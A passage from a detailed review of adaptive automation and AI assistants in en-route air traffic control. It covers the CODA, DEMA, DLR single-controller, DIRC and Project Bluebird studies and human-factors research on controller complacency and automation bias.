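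CODA's transition rules are stricter. If the estimate is lost, CODA drops from Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light, or from Proactive-Light to Manual. Read literally, these rules mean that a loose electrode could leave the controller with no help at the busiest minute. Moving from Manual back to Proactive-Light doesn't require an estimate, so the high traffic score would restore the recommendations a minute later. If the lost-estimate rule still applied, CODA would immediately return to Manual and repeat the cycle every minute, although the waiting times are meant to prevent such instability.

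The rule is probably meant to allow Proactive-Light in this case, and a developer could easily correct it. But the mistake reflects a common assumption that less automation is always the cautious choice. Suddenly withdrawing help at peak traffic may be more dangerous than continuing to offer it.

### What controllers asked for

Three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024 helped the project develop its display and policy. Eight expert controllers, all instructors with more than 15 years of experience, and five students took part. The experts valued delegation for routine tasks but wanted to see what CODA was doing and understand its task labels.

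In Proactive-Strong, the prototype gave the controller 5 seconds to veto a task. At the last workshop, controllers called this "much too short" and said that 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. In the simple queue model used earlier, with 15-second tasks and a controller who is busy 83% of the time, extending the window from 5 to 15 seconds would only reduce the share of windows that expire before she is free from about 79% to about 71%. Real controllers can sometimes glance at a message while talking, but a notification that appears during a long exchange with a pilot may still go unread.

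The controllers' other suggestion is more promising. They wanted to be able to take a task back at any time until CODA started it. For a task that isn't due for several minutes, this gives the controller much more time than any practical veto window, and she can choose a quiet moment to decide.

The controllers also wanted advance warning of mode changes. They plan about 5 minutes ahead, and one commented that 3 minutes "becomes uncomfortable". The waiting times in the worked example don't meet this request, because they would give the controller only a minute's warning of Proactive-Strong unless the display also showed the forecast.

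Only two expert controllers attended the last workshop, so these figures are a starting point for tests, not a standard. But the workshops did change the design. *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, by Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, describes an interim version based on the temporary assumption that controllers could not override the assistant. In the later version, they can select Manual, reject a recommendation, veto an action or take a task back. Veyrié and colleagues therefore describe CODA as a hybrid of adaptive and adaptable automation.

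### The simulation in Madrid

Four controllers tested CODA in a human-in-the-loop simulation in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes three traffic patterns. Traffic rose gradually in one, fell gradually in another, and had two sharp peaks with a medium load between them in the third. People playing the pilots spoke to the controllers, and yellow circles marked the flights under AI control.

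Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to controllers needing time to learn the system and having to monitor flights under AI control. The simulation showed no measurable effect on how much traffic the sector could handle.

The workload result matters because CODA is meant to prevent excessive workload. With only four controllers, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction. Bonelli's presentation gives no figures for any of these effects, so it is hard to judge how large the improvements were. A notice CODA published in July 2025 listed workload among the improvements, but Bonelli's later account is safer to rely on because it explains why workload stayed the same.

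The simulation also tested a different kind of delegation from the one in the published policy. Veyrié and colleagues specify that individual non-critical tasks are delegated and that separation stays with the controller, but for technical reasons the prototype divided whole flights between the controller and the AI. At its lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each flight proposed for delegation. At its higher level, the system assigned flights to the AI automatically, and the controller could take them back.

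This makes it hard to use the reduction in conflicts as evidence for the published policy. Taking over a flight can spare the controller a whole series of decisions, while taking over a code change saves a few seconds of routine work. Handing over flights also creates the mixed conflicts that troubled the Maastricht controllers. Delegating tasks might therefore be safer but less useful than what the four controllers tried, though nobody can tell from this simulation.

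### Triggers from the brain

The idea of using brain signals to trigger help is much older than CODA. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested it in a realistic air traffic control environment in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*. Their system used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to calculate an index of mental workload. This index triggered the adaptive automation. Marsman and colleagues cite this experiment and the work of Di Flumeri and colleagues as evidence that adaptive automation can reduce mental workload and keep controllers involved.

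According to Bonelli, EEG reliably assessed the controllers' current state in CODA's simulation, but predicting their future state was harder. The forecasts of workload and fatigue were reasonably good, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and varied too little. This is a problem for a policy that relies on predictions to act before the peak.

Even an accurate trigger can produce many false alarms, because overload is rare. Suppose a controller is overloaded in 5% of minutes, and the trigger detects 90% of these minutes but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, it would signal overload correctly in 270 minutes and wrongly in 570, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

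CODA's waiting times would help if errors were independent from one minute to the next. Requiring alarms in two consecutive minutes would then reduce the false ones to about 57, but it would add a minute's delay and miss some overload. However, errors in physiological signals often last longer than a minute. For example, many things other than workload affect heart rate. Veyrié and colleagues also warn that some mental states affect the body only after a delay, and that studies disagree about the effects of others.

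Three former controllers told Marsman and colleagues that some stress makes a controller more efficient, so stress isn't always a sign that a controller needs help. The researchers therefore wanted CODA to consider whether the controller's actions were still effective before responding to stress. The later policy combines everything into one index from 1 to 3 and has no separate measure of how well the controller is working.

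### A trigger based on decisions

The controller's decisions could also trigger the assistant to take on more work. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support for Air Traffic*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) point out that most triggers respond to workload that has already increased. They wanted to intervene earlier, when a controller starts making decisions that will cause more work later. An earlier study they cite found that about half of the solutions controllers chose after a short-term conflict alert created further conflicts.

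The system tracked pairs of aircraft that were on course to lose separation soon. If a controller's instruction increased the number of these pairs, the software compared it with four alternatives of its own. It counted the instruction as "self-complicating" if the best alternative would have caused a smaller increase. Once the controller had given a certain number of self-complicating instructions, the system began recommending solutions to conflicts, which she had 15 seconds to accept or reject.

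In a simplified simulation, adaptive decision support made traffic safer and more efficient than manual control. But participants who received more of this support were more frustrated and less accepting of it, and their workload ratings did not improve. IJtsma and colleagues concluded that adaptive decision support is problematic unless software can better infer what the controller intends. They suggested helping controllers integrate information instead, and leaving the decisions to them.

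The frustration is understandable, because a controller may briefly accept a new conflict when she already knows how she will solve it, and the software then counts her plan as a mistake. The result is also a reason not to judge an adaptive system by safety alone. Controllers who find an assistant irritating may switch it off or reject its suggestions without reading them, which would remove the safety benefit.

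### Being monitored

A physiological trigger requires controllers to let a machine assess their state of mind throughout their work. CODA's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) assumes that this is allowed. That avoids the difficult question of whether controllers will agree to wear the sensor, which a project can't answer just by showing that the sensor works.

The controllers in Toulouse asked how the system inferred fatigue and workload, and what it should show them. They wanted a simple alert such as "FATIGUE", with details available on request, because a constant display would be distracting. It could also make people watch themselves instead of the traffic. Some suggested that CODA alert the supervisor when a controller was overloaded or tired. This could help someone who is too busy to ask for relief, but it would also turn a personal support tool into one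 that reports to management.

Controllers have good reason to ask who keeps such data and for how long. After an incident, a record of high fatigue could be used against a controller, even if the estimate was wrong or the roster caused the fatigue. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, but whether stress counts is less clear. Even where the law permits monitoring, it would be reasonable to require employers to keep the data out of disciplinary and licensing decisions.

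Traffic and task load raise fewer of these concerns because the control system already records them. CODA's policy lets these two indices trigger Proactive-Light on their own. Given the weak predictions of stress and vigilance, it may be better to start with these two and add physiological signals only if they prove useful enough to justify the intrusion.

### Delegating before the peak

Adaptable automation is less demanding if the controller can delegate work in advance. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, a Swedish study of an assistant called DEMA (Digital Enroute Air Traffic Management Assistant). They wanted the assistant to take the controller's current workload into account, but they did not test a trigger based on workload. They tried two ideas in a simulator with a handful of experienced controllers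 and other experts, then developed a third with them.

The participants found it workable for DEMA to coordinate a flight near the sector boundary, although it showed them too much detail. They had more doubts about letting it resolve conflicts between one aircraft and three others. Any of those aircraft could request a new route at any time, and the participants didn't know how DEMA would respond. They also worried about losing their skills if it handled most situations and returned only the difficult ones.

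Their own idea was more modest. An aircraft flying from Norway to Poland has to go around a restricted area, and it may be half an hour before it can take a direct route. Soon after take-off, the controller tells DEMA to watch for when the direct route clears the area. When DEMA reports that it does, the controller spends about 10 seconds checking the route for conflicts. Participants trusted DEMA to check for restricted areas, but not for conflicts.

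This arrangement largely avoids the choice between adaptive and adaptable automation. While she has time, the controller decides what to delegate, and the assistant contacts her only when there is something to do. The 10-second check could still come at a busy moment, but she can postpone it because the aircraft stays on its existing route in the meantime.

Controllers could use the same approach to prepare for a peak. During a quiet period, a controller might tell the assistant to take over all routine code changes whenever the sector is expected to hold more than eight aircraft. The assistant would then take over automatically, but under a rule she had chosen and at a time she could predict. Eight aircraft won't always create the same workload, so she would still need an easy way to start the help sooner or stop it. Neither the CODA simulation nor the DEMA study tested rules that controllers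 set themselves. Such rules would need no sensors and could be tried with the traffic forecasts control centres already have.

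## Does sharing the work let a team handle more traffic safely?

Handing aircraft to an assistant frees time only if the controller spends less time watching each one than she would have spent controlling it. Suppose N aircraft enter a sector each hour and the assistant controls a share d of them. If the controller spends c seconds on each of her own aircraft and m seconds monitoring each of the assistant's, her work in an hour takes

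N[(1 − d)c + dm] seconds.

The executive in the earlier example handles 50 aircraft an hour at 60 seconds each, which keeps her busy 83% of the time. If the assistant takes a third of the aircraft and she spends 15 seconds monitoring each of those, her work averages 40 + 5 = 45 seconds per aircraft, or 2,250 seconds an hour. She is then busy 62.5% of the time, below the 70% threshold for overload.

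The saving is Nd(c − m) seconds, so it shrinks as monitoring takes longer and disappears when m equals c. The table shows this for an assistant that takes a third of the aircraft.

| Monitoring per delegated aircraft | Time busy at 50 aircraft an hour | Aircraft an hour at the 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 56% | 63 |
| 15 s | 62.5% | 56 |
| 30 s | 69% | 50 |
| 45 s | 76% | 46 |
| 60 s | 83% | 42 |

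At more than 60 seconds, delegation would add to her work. That can happen if she checks the assistant's plans by redoing the analysis.

The formula overstates the benefit of delegation because it treats all aircraft as equally demanding, while assistants such as DIRC take the simpler flights. If the third that the assistant takes would have needed only 30 seconds each by hand, the rest must need 75 seconds each to keep the average at 60. Delegation then lowers the controller's workload from 83% to 76%, a third of the reduction in the original example. This fits the Maastricht simulation, where controllers delegated flights for most of the flight time but still gave about half of the instructions.

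A low m is also ambiguous, because the assistant may need little watching or the controller may be watching it too little. Her workload looks equally good in both cases, so any claim about capacity needs evidence about safety as well as workload.

### Two and three times the traffic

NASA tested much larger traffic increases in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Thomas Prevot, Jeffrey Homola and colleagues at its Ames Research Center ran human-in-the-loop simulations of automated separation at about two and three times the traffic levels of the time. Software on the ground detected conflicts, calculated new routes or altitudes, and sent routine changes to the aircraft by data link. Controllers handled the exceptions, such as conflicts that appeared at short notice.

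The formula shows why NASA gave the software so much of the work. To handle 100 aircraft an hour with the workload she now has at 50, the controller would have to delegate two thirds of them, if monitoring each delegated aircraft takes 15 seconds. To handle 150, she would have to delegate eight out of nine, and monitoring them would take two thirds of her working time. NASA's concept avoided this by having the software find conflicts, so controllers didn't have to watch every aircraft. This makes safety depend much more on how well the software works.

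At the time, American planners thought traffic might double or triple by about 2025. It didn't, and later projects have had more modest aims.

### One controller instead of two

DLR asked whether one controller with better tools could do the work of a pair. One reason for caution is that a lone controller's high workload contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen in southern Germany, which killed 71 people.

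Hunger and colleagues tested the idea in autumn 2023 with seven controllers from Germany and Austria, simulating a Maastricht sector over north-west Germany at 40% and 80% of its declared capacity. Each controller worked alone with six support tools and in a pair without them. One tool highlighted conflicts expected within 5 minutes, another automatically accepted neighbouring sectors' requests if they created no conflict, and a third proposed conflict-free routes when asked. The others listed aircraft by when they would leave the sector, mapped expected traffic density, and played sounds for events such as a new arrival. The researchers analysed 47 minutes of each run.

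| | Pair, 40% | Alone, 40% | Pair, 80% | Alone, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Losses of separation, all runs | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Exit altitude errors per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Controller's time speaking on the radio, per run | 395 s | 48 s | 608 s | 55 s |

The controllers working alone had no losses of separation in 14 runs, while the pairs had seven in 11. This difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in how often aircraft left the sector at an altitude other than the one agreed. All the error counts are higher than in real operations because the people playing pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately left mistakes uncorrected.

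The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that one person is as safe as two, because the controllers working alone had tools that the pairs lacked, including the one that highlighted conflicts. A pair with the same tools might have done even better.

Data link makes the comparison harder to interpret. In the single-controller runs, every simulated aircraft could receive basic instructions by data link. At 80% of capacity, this cut the controller's speaking time from about 10 minutes to less than one, which freed about a fifth of the run. Hunger and colleagues call data link the main enabler of the concept. Their simulated replies came about as fast as voice replies, although they give 2 minutes as the usual data link response time today. Head-on jets can close 30 nautical miles in that time, so a controller would still use the radio for anything urgent. Where many aircraft lack data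 link, the controller would also need the radio for routine instructions.

In quiet traffic, controllers working alone seemed to do slightly worse than pairs. They made 5.8 exit altitude errors per run, compared with 4.3 for pairs, and sent a few aircraft across the wrong sector boundary, which no pair did. Hunger and colleagues suggest that a planner might have caught some of these errors, since agreeing exit conditions is the planner's main job and none of the tools highlighted a wrong exit altitude.

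### Did the tools add work?

When prompted for an instantaneous self-assessment, controllers rated their workload at 2.39 out of 5 on average, between "relaxed" and "comfortable", with no significant difference between working alone and in a pair. They answered the prompts faster when alone, in 6.6 seconds instead of 8.3. They may have had more time to spare when alone, or they may have been slower in a pair just because they were talking to their partner. In questionnaires after the runs, however, controllers reported slightly higher workload when alone.

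Response times were less reassuring in another DLR trial, a simulation with twelve controllers described in *The Impact of Single Controller Operation Versus Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* (Hunger and Materne, 2025). Like the trial discussed above, it compared two staffing arrangements at two traffic levels, but both levels were above 80% of capacity, rather than 40% and 80%. It appears to be the follow-up that Hunger and colleagues had announced, with more participants and heavier traffic.

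Workload ratings again did not differ significantly between working alone and in a pair, but this time controllers took significantly longer to answer the prompts when alone. If slow answers are a sign of high workload, an assumption made in both studies, the advantage of working alone in the 2023 trial had reversed at higher traffic.

Hunger and Materne draw a more favourable conclusion from how workload grew with traffic. When traffic rose by 10%, workload rose by 14% in pairs but 10% for controllers working alone. However, percentages can mislead when the starting points differ. For example, a 7-point rise would be 14% for a controller in a pair who started at 50, but 10% for a lone controller who started at 70.

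They also calculate that moving from a pair to a single controller raises workload by only 2–3% for each 10% of additional traffic per controller. But a controller who replaces a pair handles twice as much traffic, a 100% increase, so her workload would rise by 20–30% if the relationship is linear. With twelve participants, a difference of that size might well not reach statistical significance. The published summary gives no figures for losses of separation, so this trial can't establish whether working alone remained safe at the higher traffic levels.

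Böhm and colleagues at DLR later wrote that the many new tools had created additional workload, and that this was why DLR introduced a digital controller that could instruct aircraft itself. This is compatible with the ratings, because data link saved the controllers a lot of time, and the tools and the planner's duties used up some of it. Controllers in a sector with little data link would still have the extra work but would save much less time.

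Even taken at face value, the 2023 trial showed one controller handling only 80% of the traffic that a sector may accept with a pair. For a sector with a declared capacity of 60 aircraft an hour, that is 48 aircraft, which is 60% more than the 30 per person that a pair handles but 20% less for the sector as a whole. Hunger and colleagues also cite an assumption that a second controller adds 60% to capacity, which would mean that one controller without special tools could handle 37.5 aircraft. The tools and data link together add 28% to that figure. The researchers chose 80% because they expected it to feel like full capacity to participants who didn't know the sector or the system, but they warn against extrapolating the results to 100%.

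Replacing a pair of controllers with one could therefore help a service that has too few people to open all its sectors, but it does less for a service whose busiest sector is already full.

### DIRC and the 125% figure

DLR reports a much larger gain from its digital controller, DIRC. *Smarter Skies*, DLR's announcement for a 2026 trade fair, says exercises with European controllers showed they could handle up to 125% of a sector's declared capacity "safely and efficiently". That would be 75 aircraft an hour in a sector limited to 60.

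DLR has not published the study behind this figure. In a presentation, Bruder (2024), the scientific lead of the project that developed DIRC, listed a validation study with controllers for autumn 2025, and the figure probably comes from that study. DLR's June 2026 announcement of the project's results doesn't give the number of controllers, the length of the runs, the arrangement DIRC was compared with or the number of losses of separation. "Up to" could also describe the best run rather than a typical one.

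The formula can at least show what the claim would require. Suppose a single controller worked with DIRC and had the same workload at 125% of capacity as at 80% in the 2023 trial. Her average time per aircraft would have to fall by 36%. If monitoring one of DIRC's aircraft took a quarter as long as controlling it, DIRC would have to handle 48% of the traffic; if monitoring took half as long, 72%.

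Either share is possible, especially in high airspace, where many flights only cruise through. But DIRC handles the easier flights, so the real share would probably have to be larger. The claim would be much easier to assess if DLR published how many aircraft DIRC controlled, how long controllers spent watching them, and how often they took back control of one.

A sector's declared capacity allows for bad weather, unusual requests and controllers of ordinary ability on an ordinary day, so a controller in a simulation may exceed it for an hour without help. To measure DIRC's contribution, researchers would need runs at 125% without it, or runs with and without it in which they raised the traffic step by step until the controllers could no longer cope.

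Other evidence that sharing the work increases capacity is weak. In CODA's simulation in Madrid, Bonelli found fewer conflicts at peak traffic but no measurable effect on throughput.

### How good is the assistant by itself?

The less reliable the assistant is, the more time the controller needs to monitor it. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has tested reliability more directly than most projects by having AI agents take the practical exams that NATS sets for new trainees.

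*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. NATS trainees start with a five-month course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. The researchers recreated the exercises in software and let the agents practise on them, but kept the exam exercises hidden, as the college does with trainees.

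For the exam, each agent controlled three 30-minute simulations alone while an instructor watched. The instructors graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale and explained their grades in writing. A separate assessor then rated each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory across all three runs. To pass, an agent needs a satisfactory rating in every skill.

The researchers also checked whether instructors agree when they grade a machine. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their rankings correlated moderately, at 0.59 on average, and were about as consistent for agents as for trainees.

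One of the two agents, Hawk, follows rules that the researchers derived from expert interviews and training materials. The other, Falcon, searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that meets its safety requirements.

| Agent and exam date | Skills rated satisfactory | Skills rated unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
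| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well on coordination because its designers made the agreed exit conditions a fixed requirement. Hawk missed three exit altitudes in January, one of them by enough to affect two other sectors. Hawk's designers then changed its rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner, and by August it met every exit altitude.

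### Separated, but not safely enough

Both agents kept aircraft separated but still failed on safety, because the examiners wanted them to ensure separation as well as maintain it. Suppose an aircraft at 33,000 feet wants to climb to 37,000, and another will cross its path at 35,000. An agent may calculate that the climbing aircraft will be well above 35,000 feet before they meet, and clear it to 37,000. This works if the aircraft climbs as fast as expected. A trainee would learn to stop the climb at 34,000 feet until the other aircraft has passed. This takes longer, but the aircraft stay apart even if the climb is slow or the radio fails.

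Hawk's examiners recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. None resulted in a loss of separation, so they would not have shown up in a count of separation losses, the main safety measure in many simulations.

At peak traffic, the controller can look away for a while if the assistant's instructions remain safe without further action. If the instructions depend on a prediction, someone has to check that the prediction is coming true. So an assistant that passed the safety exam would reduce m, but one that only avoids losses of separation might not.

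In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic services' trade association CANSO, NATS researcher Richard Cannon gave another explanation for the early failures. The team had limited how far ahead one of the agents could plan so that it could keep up with an exam in real time, and this weakened its long-term planning. Cannon blamed a lack of processing power and considered the underlying design sound.

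This may be right for that agent, but it can't fully explain both. Hawk improved after its designers changed its rules, and the safety criticisms were about which risks the agents allowed. Faster hardware wouldn't make an agent stop the climb at 34,000 feet unless its designers had designed it to give weight to that margin.

The exam is also easier than a controller's job. The agents sent their instructions through software, so they didn't have to speak to pilots or understand them. The researchers agreed the coordination with other sectors in advance, and they could switch the wind off. Even an agent that fully passed would only match a trainee at the end of the introductory course. But neither Hawk nor Falcon uses the large learned models behind much of AI's recent progress, so their grades don't show the best AI could do in this exam.

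### Testing plans before using them

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a newer Bluebird agent designed to address the safety problem by simulating each plan before giving any instructions. Mallard tests the plan with different winds, slow responses from pilots, and a loss of communication in which aircraft continue on their last instruction for 15 minutes. If any of these leads to a loss of separation, it tries another solution and simulates the whole sector again, in case solving one conflict has created another.

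Mallard works only in airspace with predefined routes, each with parallel lanes on either side. It chooses between lanes, altitudes and speeds because allowing arbitrary headings could create far too many combinations to search in time. Controllers who reviewed its behaviour found it similar to expert reasoning, and it resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, but Kent and colleagues had not yet carried out the full evaluation.

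The project has also built a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the airspace that the London control centre manages. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin uses records of more than 20 million flights to reproduce the variation in how aircraft climb and descend. The twin can also take in live data, so an agent can control a copy of today's traffic while human controllers handle the real aircraft.

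Such a shadow trial would expose an agent to ordinary traffic, not designed tests. But it can't show exactly what would have happened with the agent in charge, because once the agent turns an aircraft that the real controller left alone, the simulation has to predict the rest of that flight. The real controller also never works with the agent, so for research on teamwork, the more useful feature of the digital twin may be that people can control the sectors next to the agent's.

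### What a few hours can't show

The 14 single-controller runs in DLR's 2023 trial had no losses of separation, but they lasted 11 hours in total, which is too short to rule out a high risk. When an event hasn't occurred in a given time, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by that time. The limit for these runs is one loss of separation every 3.7 hours, and for the seven runs at 80% of capacity it is one every 1.8 hours. The true rate is probably much lower, but these runs alone can't establish that.

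Researchers would need 30,000 hours without a loss of separation to show in the same way that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours, or a little under one a year for a sector open day and night. Those 30,000 hours would take about 38,000 runs of the length DLR used.

Software can cover part of this. The London digital twin runs up to 200 times faster than real time, so an agent working alone could complete 30,000 hours in about six days. Tests that include a human controller would still have to run in real time. The simulation also covers only the problems its designers include, and Pepper and colleagues leave rare events, such as radio failures and aircraft straying into controlled airspace, to future work.

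Few participants also means little variety among controllers. If one controller in 20 tended to lose track of delegated aircraft, a group of seven would have a 70% chance of including no such controller, and a group of twelve would have a 54% chance. The seven in DLR's 2023 trial were all men, with an average age of 31. Volunteers may also be more interested in new technology than their colleagues, though they could equally be its sharpest critics.

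The briefing makes participants even less typical. DLR's controllers spent a day learning about the sector and the tools, then worked through runs in which researchers had scripted sick passengers, diversions and communication failures, so they had good reason to expect trouble within the hour. A controller who has worked with a reliable assistant for months expects much less trouble, and may be in the third hour of a shift. Hunger and colleagues also list weather, military activity, several single controllers working next to each other, and failure of the support tools as open questions. Tool failure becomes more serious as capacity rises, because the controller may have to take over more aircraft than the sector could accept without the assistant.

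Longer trials could reduce some of these problems. Researchers could have controllers work full shifts with an assistant for several weeks, without telling them when it would make a mistake. A shadow or supervised trial could also run for thousands of hours at a traffic level the sector can already handle safely without the assistant, before anyone raised the limit. This would delay the gain in capacity, but it would show how often controllers have to correct the assistant and whether they still notice when it needs correcting.

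## Why do controllers miss an assistant's errors, and what helps?

An assistant that makes a mistake every few weeks is much safer overall than one that makes a mistake every few minutes, but the controller is less likely to catch each mistake because she hasn't learned to watch the assistant closely. The psychologist Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators had begun to supervise computers instead of controlling the process by hand.

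### The work that automation leaves

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is usually monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and both are harder for someone who no longer does the work by hand.

Taking over from automation requires more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator has had less practice. The operator also needs a current picture of the situation, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in for a failed computer doesn't have that time.

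People are bad at monitoring, even though it looks easy. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

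She also saw a problem that closer attention would not fix. If a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't verify those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. For example, a controller can see that a proposed descent takes one aircraft away from another, but not whether the software used the correct wind data.

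Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and some parts of it fit air traffic control better than others. The half-hour limit on attention applies to displays where little happens, such as a quiet sector at night. Plenty happens at a traffic peak, and controllers miss errors then for other reasons.

### Three ways to miss the same mistake

Suppose an assistant proposes descending an aircraft to 31,000 feet while another aircraft nearby is climbing to the same altitude. The assistant's data doesn't include the second aircraft's new clearance.

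The controller might look at both aircraft and not realise that they will meet, because the assistant has been handling them and she hasn't followed either one. This is the out-of-the-loop problem. Or she might approve the descent without looking for other traffic, because the last 200 proposals were fine. Researchers call this complacency, which means checking automation less than one should. Or she might notice the other aircraft climbing and approve the descent anyway, because she assumes the assistant has allowed for it. This is automation bias, which means giving a machine's advice more weight than the other evidence.

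Researchers draw these distinctions slightly differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, as when an assistant fails to flag a conflict and nobody looks for one.

Complacency and automation bias can also occur together. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. They recorded how much information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Most checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Some people who checked too little still avoided the error, so complacency makes automation bias more likely but not certain.

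### Why other tasks matter

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to do several tasks in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the engines. People missed many more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when watching the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. This complacency therefore seems to come largely from how people divide their attention, which makes it a particular problem at traffic peaks.

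Controllers also have a reason not to check, because finding a rare error takes so much time. Suppose 99 of every 100 proposals from an assistant are correct, and checking one takes 19 seconds, the average time to settle a request in the test by Böhm and colleagues. The controller would then spend about 32 minutes checking for each error she found. The executive in the earlier example has only 10 free minutes an hour at the peak, so finding one error would take all her free time for more than three hours. If the assistant were right 999 times in 1,000, it would take all her free time for more than 31 hours.

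The psychologist Neville Moray argued that missing an error doesn't prove that a person is complacent, because even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere. To show complacency, researchers have to establish how often the person should have checked.

A heavy load can also make people rely on the machine less. Bainbridge quoted a 1972 observation that operators let a computer make most of the assignments when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. She also described a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. At peak traffic, then, some controllers might accept everything the assistant suggests, while others might take back work they don't have time for.

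### Watching instead of controlling

The out-of-the-loop problem can occur even when a person has nothing else to do. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and automated it to different degrees with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed, people with lower situation awareness were slower to decide. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had during the task. They could still report basic facts about the situation but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If so, telling controllers to look at the display more often won't be enough.

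Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control*, compared controllers' performance when actively controlling traffic and when only monitoring it. The FAA expected airlines to choose more of their own routes, which would leave controllers with more monitoring and less direct control. Each controller worked four 30-minute scenarios, combining active control or monitoring with a low or high task load. Monitoring felt easier, but it lowered situation awareness, and awareness fell further as the load rose. The controllers did not perceive any difference in their own awareness, which is a good reason to distrust questionnaires about it.

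Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman also compared the two roles, in an experiment published in 2001, and found that controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they monitored traffic than when they controlled it. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), they gave experienced, fully qualified controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

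Judging an aid by one conflict is a narrow test, but it is hard to avoid because people trust an assistant most before its first failure, and each participant can experience that failure only once. If the aid had failed every few minutes, the controllers would have stopped relying on it, and the experiment would no longer have measured how they respond to an error from an aid they trust.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

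In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that more automation improves performance while it works but makes performance worse when it fails. Several of them had examined this trade-off in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. It is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The degree of automation ("DOA") is higher if a machine does more of a given stage of the work or if it takes over later stages, such as choosing and acting.

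Because the experiments used different tasks and measures, the 2014 analysis compared rankings. It ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by each outcome, then calculated Kendall's tau for the two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

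| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

If there are no ties, +0.51 means that the more automated condition had better routine performance in about three quarters of comparisons, and −0.34 means that it had worse performance after a failure in about two thirds. The evidence that automation improves routine performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worsens performance after a failure. The reduction in workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and two of the twelve experiments found a strong increase in workload.

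The most useful finding for designers comes from six of the experiments, which compared automation that only supported the analysis of a situation with automation that also supported the choice of action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The researchers suggested that choosing actions themselves helps people maintain situation awareness, and recommended keeping them involved in the choice if a return to manual control is a serious concern.

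The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments seem to have contributed to it, and the same Berlin group ran both. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Only three used experts, and although Metzger and Parasuraman reported a benefit in routine performance and a cost after a failure, the analysis scored their experiment as zero on both, possibly because it treated any difference that wasn't statistically significant as no difference.

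### The dispute over expert operators

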